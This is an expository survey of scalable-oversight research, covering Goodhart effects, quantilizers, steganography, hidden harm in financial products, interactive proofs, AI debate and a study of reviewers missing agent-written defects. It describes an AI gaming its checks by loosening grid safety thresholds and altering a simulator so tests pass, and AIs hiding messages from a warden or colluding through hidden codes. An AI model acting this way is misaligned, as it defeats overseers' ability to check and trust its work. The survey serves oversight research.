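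In general, feedback cannot detect any change in values that averages to zero under every belief the reviewer might form. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, feedback determines how good each outcome is relative to the others, and small mistakes in modelling the reviewer's beliefs cause only small errors. In four simple tests with a simulated reviewer, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the version that accounted for the reviewer's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

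People don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features. They proved that the ambiguity disappears when the reviewer's beliefs, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. If a reviewer cares about health and freedom, and some reports show health alone while others show both, an AI can learn from the ratings how much each one matters. But if the reviewer always assumes that healthy societies are free, the AI can learn only the value of the two together, so it could not learn from the ratings that a healthy dictatorship is bad.

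Lang and Forré also propose using a broader model of the reviewer when an exact one is not available. This is enough if the broader model can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from a large AI model's internal representations, but have not tested this.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers the extreme case in which training rewards only a system's words, while its users care only about what it does. The paper's theorem concludes that such systems will, on average, promise more than they deliver. But the basic assumptions imply only that two actions accompanied by the same text earn the same reward. The conclusion also depends on assuming that training favours helpful-sounding text, which is plausible for a chatbot but which the mathematics does not establish.

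### How large the errors can get

A reviewer could accept a score that was usually a little wrong, but rare, very large errors are dangerous because a search for the highest score will find them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is a plan's real value and *X* is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. Wealth is heavy-tailed, while height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

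In a best-of-*n* search, a planner generates *n* plans and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the average real value of the winning plan when plans' values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors in the scores are independent of those values. Light-tailed errors follow the same bell curve. Heavy-tailed errors exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1.

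| Plans compared | Winner's value, light-tailed errors | Winner's value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

When errors are light-tailed, a plan with a very high score usually has both fairly high value and fairly high error, so a longer search finds better plans. When errors are heavy-tailed, the winner is almost always the plan with the largest error, and a large error is not evidence of high value. Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results. If the errors are independent of value and light-tailed enough, and value has no upper limit, the winner's expected value grows without limit as the required score rises. If the errors have a much heavier tail than value does, the winner's expected value falls back to the average across plans.

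They call the second result "catastrophic Goodhart", but it means only that the plan the search selects is no better or worse than one picked at random. The search can select a much worse plan only if the largest errors occur among the worst plans.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that selecting plans for a high score can favour bad ones even when the score seems well behaved. In their construction, the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every level of real value, so a sample of ordinary plans would show no bias against good ones. But worse plans have heavier-tailed errors. As the required score rises, a growing share of the plans that reach it are bad, and their expected value falls without limit. This resembles Armstrong's siren worlds, except that no designer is involved.

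They also simulated a simple recommendation system, using a measure of satisfaction that underestimated how far the recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a real satisfaction of 986. The highest real satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

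A strong correlation therefore gives little assurance if errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that, in that case, a score with a correlation of 0.99 should not be used to select a group smaller than the top 14% of plans, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 remains useful down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI and adds that a trained system does not fully achieve even the imperfect objective its developers wrote down.

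In RLHF, developers usually limit the damage from optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this protection can fail. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some other model has an enormous average score and a penalty close to zero. That model behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally produces an answer with an extremely high score. An answer that scores 1,000,000 adds 100 to the average even if it appears only once in 10,000 answers. Such models exist in theory, but ordinary training might not find them.

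To see whether real scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues had one model generate 16,000 pieces of text and another score them. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimising similar scores too hard made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors and value were not independent. They illustrate the effect of such dependence with a score that is exactly right for very good and very bad plans, but has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores still go to mediocre plans.

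### Choosing at random from the best

Nobody knows the shape of the errors in advance, so a method that works for any shape would help. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which formalises Armstrong's idea of picking at random among acceptable worlds. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, such as the plans people would be likely to propose. It ranks them by score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*.

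The draw can make any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the hidden harm of plan *a* is *c*(*a*), and never less than zero, it follows that

expected harm with the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm in the base distribution

Suppose a careful team could produce a million equally likely plans, and exactly one of them is a catastrophe with the most attractive summary. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve. The table gives them in standard deviations above the average.

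| Method | Average score | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest-scoring plan | 4.9 | Certain |

The quantilizer sacrifices some apparent benefit to greatly reduce risk. On Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, drawing from the top 1% applies about 6.6 bits, compared with about 20 for choosing the best of a million. The limit on harm holds however convincing the catastrophic plan's summary is.

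The guarantee depends on how rare catastrophic plans are in the base distribution. If 2% of the original plans were catastrophic and all of them had excellent summaries, the top 1% could all be catastrophic. This could happen if the plans came from an AI with almost the right values. Small risks also add up. Someone who used the top-1% method in the table for 1,000 separate decisions, with a new set of plans each time, would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe. Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

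Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, pointed out that the guarantee assumes hidden effects are mostly harms, or at least that hidden benefits have an upper limit. Suppose that one human plan in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 1,000,000 and another has a hidden cost of the same size. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. If the costly plan has a high score and the beneficial one a low score, drawing from the top-scoring half doubles the chance of the cost and removes the benefit, for an average loss of 2,000. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only simply imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

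Carey's post *when to use quantilization* suggests that this unlimited case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous AI, because even ordinary actions might have enormous effects on the distant future. Quantilizers would suit more limited tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people's own actions are known to be fairly safe.

Carey also tried the method on three simple computer tasks with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Programs that maximised the score exploited its flaws in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. But only one quantilizer, in a task about a hopping robot, clearly outperformed simple imitation of human players. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse.

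### How much people would have to specify

A more ambitious remedy is to describe what people want in enough detail that even a perfect optimiser would be safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information such a description would need when the objective depends only on outcomes.

In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for a power grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An AI that took random actions would be unlikely to do anything so dangerous, because causing that much harm takes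 great skill.

Designers can forbid any particular trick once they know about it, but there may be too many tricks to list. The theorem expresses this as a minimum number of bits that an objective must contain about what people want:

bits ≥ *D*/*p*

Here *p* is a capable AI's best chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. *D* measures the gap between a safe result and the result of optimising a random objective. Dividing by *p* reflects that most safe outcomes will be unattainable. If only one in a billion is attainable, designers must describe about a billion of them to be reasonably sure of including one the AI can reach.

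The minimum depends heavily on *D*. On a scale where a safe result is worth 0.5 and a random objective leads to a result worth about 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which people could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent, because they suppose that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. The theorem gives a figure that large only if safe outcomes are so rare that singling one out takes terabytes.

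The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But real values have patterns, so someone who learns that people object to being tortured in Paris can infer that they would object to it in Rome. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where an AI that learns about one member of a group knows about all of them. They argue that the minimum would still be very large, since each group might be as hard to attain as a single outcome. However, the extension still assumes that no pattern connects one group with another, and a rule such as "nobody is ever in agony" applies to every group. The theorem is therefore much weaker evidence against objectives built from general rules than against long lists of good and bad outcomes.

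Another of their theorems, a more encouraging one, shows that even if people can convey very little about what they want, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimisation that together do better than acting without any information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", because too little optimisation achieves nothing and too much leads to disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example follows the same pattern, with the best result at an intermediate amount of optimisation. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it, and a reviewer who sees only the score may notice no change when the AI passes it.

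### What the models leave out

Most of these models fix the summary rule in advance and do not let the reviewer ask questions. None includes an honest author who could write "you would reject this if you understood it". They are therefore mainly relevant to the weak reading. Lang and colleagues note that letting the reviewer question the AI could help, but this raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

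Their model also leaves out an AI that writes the reports itself. The reviewer sees logs that depend only on what happened, whereas a real AI managing a client's savings could tell the client that the savings were growing when they weren't. The reviewer's values are also fixed, so the model can't represent an AI that gradually persuades a person to like the result.

Finding out which model applies is also hard, because the answer depends on events too rare to observe. If a developer checks 30,000 randomly chosen plans and finds no dangerous exaggeration, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a search through a billion plans would encounter about 100,000 dangerous exaggerations and could select any of them.

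Finally, the reviewers in these models have unlimited time to think. Lang and colleagues' reviewer averages over every history that could have produced a log, and a summary can be sufficient in the statistical sense even if nobody could work out the answer from it. For example, a program's source code and inputs determine whether it will ever delete its owner's files, but someone who has read every line may have no practical way to find out.

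## Results from cryptography and complexity theory on hiding and checking

Cryptographers and complexity theorists study reviewers with limited computing time. Some of their results show how to hide things from such a reviewer, and others show how a reviewer can check far more than anyone could read.

### Hidden messages

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden. The warden agrees to carry their messages because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery, but he insists on reading everything. The prisoners need steganography, which hides the existence of a secret message, because ordinary encryption would produce a page of gibberish and give them away.

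To judge how well their letters hide the plan, one has to compare them with the letters of prisoners who have nothing to hide. In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed measuring the difference by *relative entropy*. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that an innocent prisoner writes letter *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a plotter does, the relative entropy is

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) × log₂ (*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

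If *D* is zero, plotters and innocent prisoners are equally likely to write any given letter, so the warden can't tell them apart by reading their letters, however much computing power he has. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the plotters, which is 93% when *D* is 0.1. *D* adds up across unrelated letters, so after 50 letters of this kind it is 5, and the plotters can be sure only that he will miss at least 3% of them.

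Real wardens have limited computing power, which makes hiding easier. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn defined secrecy through a game. The warden first collects as many innocent letters as he likes. He then receives either more innocent letters or letters with hidden messages, and must say which. His *advantage* is the difference between how often he says "hidden" in the two cases. A system is secure if every efficient warden's advantage becomes negligible as the prisoners' secret key gets longer.

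Cryptographers have proved that secure systems for hiding messages exist if, and only if, there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is thought to be an example. Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, so a general method for catching hidden messages would also break that cryptography.

The proof uses a secret key that labels every possible letter 0 or 1, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender drafts ordinary letters until one has the right label, then sends it. An innocent prisoner could have written any of these letters, and every word may be true. The proof assumes the sender can keep producing fresh, natural drafts, and Hopper and colleagues call this assumption the weakest point of their constructions.

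It also assumes that the sender can choose what to write. If a report has 1,024 equally natural wordings, the choice among them can carry at most 10 hidden bits. If the facts determine every entry on a form, the form can carry none. Standard forms therefore help, but even one bit can tell an accomplice whether to act.

If the visible text is true and mentions everything important, a message hidden in it does not by itself deceive the reviewer. But the message can be dangerous if the reviewer relies on the accomplice as an independent check. For instance, Bostrom's proposal to compare the answers of several oracles works only if the oracles can't agree on a lie, and hidden messages in their published answers could let them agree on one.

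The reviewer can respond by having someone else rewrite the summary. Wartime postal censors did this with letters. One is said to have changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original wording was a code. Light editing does not always work, because Hopper and colleagues proved that a sender who builds in redundancy can get hidden messages past a warden who may change each letter only to a limited extent. A warden who may replace every letter with a fresh one destroys whatever was hidden.

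For a summary, this means having an independent writer, who isn't colluding with the original one, write up the stated facts from scratch. This removes anything hidden in the wording, but a message can survive in the choice of facts, such as which of ten true achievements the summary mentions. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model conveyed an applicant's nationality through its tone. To remove that message, a rewriter would have had to drop the tone, for example by giving only the income and expenses as numbers.

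Hidden codes can arise without anyone intending them. In 2017, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler examined CycleGAN, an image translator that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. Its training rewarded both realistic maps and accurate recovery of the original photographs from them. The recovered photographs contained details, such as black dots on a white roof, that seemed to be missing from the maps. The program had stored these details in colour variations too faint for people to notice. Adding a little noise to the maps made the recovered photographs worse.

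Nobody had asked for a code, but training rewarded the program both for making plausible maps and for keeping information that plausible maps don't show. A hidden signal let it do both. The sender and the receiver were parts of one system and had trained together, which made it easy for them to develop a shared code. Researchers have found that some language models can pass simple hidden messages in tests, though how reliably they do so varies greatly between models and tasks.

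### Harm that no efficient check can find

Cryptographic methods can also hide the harm itself, even from a reviewer who has all the relevant data. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2010) gives an example from finance.

A bank owns many loans, grouped into classes by features such as the borrower's location and credit score. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans will all default. In the other classes, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The bank packages the loans into many products, each containing loans from different classes. A product pays a fixed amount unless far more than half its loans default, in which case it pays nothing. Everyone can see which loans are in each product.

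Suppose each product contains 100 loans and pays nothing if more than 65 of them default.

| Lemons among the 100 loans | Chance that the product pays nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 45% |

If 5% of the loans are lemons and the bank assigns loans at random, most products contain about five lemons, and fewer than 0.5% of products fail. But the bank could choose a tenth of its products and put 30 lemons in each. Almost 5% of all products would then fail, even though the bank has the same loans. Arora and colleagues call the rigged products a "booby trap".

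A buyer with unlimited computing power could avoid being fooled by checking every possible set of classes and refusing to buy if any set appeared too often in some group of products. Random assignment almost never puts the same classes together so often, so the buyer would not need to know which classes were lemons. But if 50 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are about 10⁸⁵ sets to check, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Counting how often each class appears would be much quicker, but it would not reveal the lemons, because every class contains the same number of loans.

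The example depends on there being no clever shortcut. Suppose there are *M* products and *N* classes, and each product contains loans from *D* classes. In an honest portfolio, the bank picks each product's classes at random. In a rigged one, it secretly chooses *m* products and 2*n* classes, and takes *d* of the loans in each chosen product from the chosen classes. The *densest subgraph assumption* is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell these two kinds of portfolio apart noticeably better than by guessing. (An algorithm is *polynomial-time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.)

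The assumption covers only booby traps of certain sizes. For example, *d* must be close to the square root of *D*, and (*md*²/*n*)² must be much smaller than *MD*²/*N*. A larger or denser trap would be easier to find.

How much buyers lose depends on the product's design. For financial products built from other financial products, Arora and colleagues calculate that lemons cost a buyer with unlimited computing power almost nothing, but can cost a buyer with realistic computing power half the expected value of the underlying loans. Products that lose value gradually are safer than ones that suddenly pay nothing, because their buyers can never lose more than the lemons would have been worth.

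This example strongly supports the weak reading, provided the assumption holds. If a bank picks its booby trap at random, any efficient test that rarely rejects an honest portfolio will also rarely reject the rigged one. It does not support the strong reading, because for each rigged portfolio there is some test that catches it. A test that already contained the list of lemons would only need to count how many were in each product.

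An honest bank employee could therefore expose the fraud by giving buyers that list, which they could check quickly. But complexity theorists believe there is no simple way to prove that a portfolio contains no booby trap, so even an honest bank might be unable to reassure its buyers. Arora and colleagues' shorter account, also called *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, adds that in some cases buyers could not prove the rigging even after losing their money.

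Buyers could avoid the problem without searching the portfolio for traps by requiring a public lottery to assign the loans, which is a form of process-based oversight. Arora and colleagues also describe tamper-proof designs for their simple setting.

The example is weaker evidence about how often such harm occurs. Random assignment almost never creates a booby trap, so something has to select for one, such as a dishonest banker, or a program that has data on which loans are bad and searches for the most profitable arrangement that buyers will accept. Arora and colleagues give no evidence that any bank has hidden lemons this way, and they expect that it would be hard to find in historical data. Such a trick also seems unnecessary to explain the ratings failures of 2008, since the agencies used simple simulations that did not look for hidden patterns.

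### Whether the assumption survived 2026

AI systems settled many long-standing conjectures about computation in 2026, and one result might seem to threaten the densest subgraph assumption. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the *exponential time hypothesis*, which held that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with *n* variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true.

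Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is at most a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This grows more slowly than *cn*, which refutes the hypothesis, but the running time is still far above any polynomial. The algorithm yields no improvement on many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

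It has no practical use either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version in the paper amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found a more elementary proof that the hypothesis is false, which Cook (2026) describes as simpler in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

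None of this contradicts the densest subgraph assumption, which is only that no polynomial-time method exists, but it does weaken the case for some related claims. For example, researchers had shown that finding the largest *clique* in a network (a group whose members are all connected to one another) would take exponential time if the exponential time hypothesis were true. As Computational Complexity points out, such conclusions may still be true even though the hypothesis is false.

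More direct evidence comes from the problem of finding a pattern planted in a random network. Suppose a network has a million members, each pair is connected with probability one half, and someone has secretly connected 100 members to one another, forming a clique. Cliques that arise by chance would have no more than about 40 members, so the planted one is detectable in principle. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) gives better methods for finding cliques of around √*n* members, or 1,000 in this network. It still treats the claim that much smaller cliques are hard to detect as a conjecture.

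*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) finds that locating a planted group that is unusually well connected, but not a complete clique, probably takes more than polynomial time in some parameter ranges. The result relies on a heuristic about which algorithms are worth considering. It also applies only to locating the group, which can be harder than detecting that one exists. A buyer who just wants to avoid rigged portfolios only needs to detect the rigging.

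Both papers appeared before the October results. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results in theoretical computer science and related fields as of 7 October, has no title about planted dense subgraphs. It includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. But this implication concerns the hardest cases of those problems, whereas a bank needs typical rigged portfolios to be hard to recognise.

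The assumption therefore seems to have survived so far, though nobody has proved it. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that some leading cryptographers are worried about further advances. A fast method for finding dense subgraphs would invalidate this example, but a planner could still hide harm using another problem that remained hard. The refutation also doesn't rule out steganography, because one-way functions can exist even if the exponential time hypothesis is false.

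### Checking a computation without repeating it

Other results favour the reviewer. Suppose a computer multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, and reports that the product is *C*. If both are 10,000 by 10,000, the usual method takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers, and a reviewer who checked *C* by repeating the work would have to do them all again.

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check. The reviewer picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, then computes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*. This is quick because each step multiplies a matrix by a single column. If *C* is correct, the two results are always the same.

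For a small example, take

*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), claimed *C* = (19 22; 43 51),

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last entry of *C* should be 50. If the reviewer picks *r* = (1, 1), then *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93), but *Cr* is (41, 94), which exposes the mistake. If *r* is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), and the mistake goes unnoticed. Here the test catches the error whenever the second number in *r* is 1, or half the time.

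Each test has at least a one-half chance of catching a wrong answer. Suppose *C* is wrong somewhere in column *j*. Changing the *j*th number in *r* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can't be zero in both cases. After 20 independent tests, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. For the large matrices, 20 tests take about 6 billion multiplications, less than 1% of the original work. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a method that multiplies *n* by *n* matrices in roughly *n*²·²⁵ steps, but for large enough matrices Freivalds's check still takes fewer steps, about *n*².

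The reviewer does not have to trust the computer or understand how it found the answer, but must choose *r* after the computer has committed to *C*. A computer given *r* in advance could produce a wrong answer that passed. A questionnaire about a future has the same weakness if the planner sees the questions first.

*Interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, extend this idea to a conversation. A powerful *prover* tries to convince a much weaker *verifier*, which asks unpredictable questions. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however clever or dishonest, has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

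A verifier can learn that two things differ without being able to see the difference. For example, a colour-blind reviewer has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. If he is right 20 times in a row, she has good evidence that the balls differ, because he would have less than a one in a million chance of doing that if they were the same colour. But she still can't see the difference, or tell from the test whether it matters.

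In 1990, complexity theorists proved that a polynomial-time verifier can use an interactive proof to check any answer that a computer could work out with a polynomial amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take exponential time. For example, the verifier can check which player can force a win in a large board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

*Probabilistically checkable proofs* require no interaction between prover and verifier. Theorists proved in 1992 that anyone with an ordinary formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading a small number of randomly chosen bits, and that this number stays fixed however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false statement fails at least half the time, so repeating the check several times makes an error very unlikely.

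A random check would probably miss a mistake in a single line of a proof, but the rewriting spreads any mistake across the whole text. Suppose someone has a list of 1,000 numbers, treats them as points on a curve given by a polynomial of degree at most 999, and writes down the curve's value at a million places. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime just over a million.) Two different curves of this kind can agree at no more than 999 places, so changing one number on the list changes about 99.9% of the million values, and a single random check would probably reveal the change.

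A probabilistically checkable proof could establish that a precisely defined horror affected nobody in a simulated population, even an enormous one, whereas a random sample of biographies could not. The rarity of a horror and the size of the population are therefore not enough to hide it from a reviewer who can demand such a proof.

However, the claim has to be formal, typically that program *P*, given input *x*, produces output *y*. "This future is good" does not have that form, because nobody has written a program that takes a complete description of a future and correctly decides whether it is good. Nobody has the complete description either. A planner could supply only a prediction, which may be wrong.

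A planner could formally prove a statement such as "the prediction program, given this plan, produces a future that the scoring program rates at 97 out of 100". But the statement would also be true of a siren world, because a siren world does get a high score. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, a perfect proof would have confirmed the winning system's measured satisfaction but shown nothing about the user's real satisfaction.

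Formal proofs are still useful against lies about calculations and for rules that people can state exactly. An engineer might prove that a power station's software never opens a certain valve above a certain pressure. The proof does not show that this rule is enough to keep the power station safe, because that depends on facts about the world.

### Debate between AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to apply some of the power of interactive proofs to questions that nobody can formalise. Two AIs give different answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one AI recommends Alaska while the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in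 time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

The judge can settle the debate without understanding everything, because the debaters can narrow the disagreement to something small. Suppose one AI claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total. The other says the total is wrong, so the first has to give a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and the second AI picks it for the next round. After about 20 rounds, they are disagreeing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

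Irving and colleagues showed that, in an idealised version of debate, a judge with polynomial time can settle the same very large class of questions as an interactive proof can. Without an opponent to challenge the argument, the judge could settle only questions whose answers have short proofs. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge is always right about the last small point in dispute.

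"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a test with a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them to support competing answers. The digits had clear correct answers and the debaters could not lie about a pixel, so this result is weak evidence about debates on moral questions. In those debates, a debater might win by working out what the judge would believe, much as a human simulator does.

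Perfect play is a large assumption. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater can give a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is wrong, but be unable to find that step. To the judge, this looks the same as a dishonest debater objecting to a sound argument.

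For example, a quick test can show that a 1,000-digit number *N* is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose the judge doesn't know this test and trusts only division. A dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime because none of the numbers from 2 to √*N* divides it, then splits this range in half and makes the same claim about each half. The honest debater knows that the claim is false for at least one half, but not which one. If *N* is the product of two primes, only one of them lies in the range, and the honest debater must guess the correct half about 1,660 times in a row to find it.

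The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the factor is either. An honest debater with unlimited computing power would find it and win, so the 2018 theorem is still correct, but it does not apply to debaters that developers could actually train. As with the rigged portfolio, a single short fact would settle the question, but here neither debater can find it.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, which changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* says how likely each is to be true. The prover must then choose one of the smaller claims and argue that its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person can judge what remains.

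Suppose the prover says that a plan is safe because all of its 1,000 steps are safe. One step is dangerous, but neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives every step a 99.9% chance of being safe. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has only about a 37% chance of being safe, so the prover has not established its claim. The prover can't strengthen its case by challenging the badly wrong estimate, because it can't tell which one that is.

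However, the same response would defeat an honest prover whose 1,000 steps were all safe. Each estimate would be only 0.1 percentage points too low, and the prover might be unable to prove such a small error to a judge. The theorem therefore assumes that true claims have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the estimates are slightly wrong. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The theorem also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that training finds the winning strategies.

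Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. A claim supported by several independent lines of evidence often has a stable argument, because small errors in each line don't overturn the conclusion. A claim that nothing in a long plan will cause a catastrophe usually doesn't, since a single dangerous step makes it false. Planners could help by choosing plans with backups, in which several things have to go wrong before anyone is harmed. Such plans would be easier to defend honestly, for much the same reason that financial products are harder to rig when their losses are gradual.

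## Experiments with people who review AI work

The theorems about debate assume that a person will judge the last small claim correctly. Experiments with human reviewers test assumptions like this, though on tasks much simpler than choosing a future.

### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python functions with the help of an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed the supplied checks, and one with a *silent defect*, a fault the checks did not reveal. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

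One function added up what each club member owed. It was supposed to subtract refunds, but the faulty version ignored them. If a member was charged $50 and then refunded $50, the function would report that they still owed $50. Testing that case would have exposed the defect, but rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test of cancelled charges might not have.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They "readily identified" the visible failures. The paper gives no percentage for these, and one would mean little, because a comment explained each failure and participants had to pass the checks before they could hand in their work.

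The 43 misses happened at different stages.

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Few of these participants were simply careless, since in 37 of the 43 cases they did more than the rules required. The main difficulty was knowing what to test. Passing checks gave a true summary that left out the decisive fact, and in 34 cases the participant never produced the evidence that would have revealed it. Only five misses came from misjudging evidence already on the screen.

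Participants also usually didn't know when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so a manager could not have used these ratings to decide which work to check again. Time was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

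Participants caught 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they made extra checks about as often as before, but chose more relevant ones and interpreted the results better. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The improvement suggests that feedback can teach people to review better, although practice may explain part of it. Outside an experiment, reviewers get this kind of feedback only if somebody discovers what they missed.

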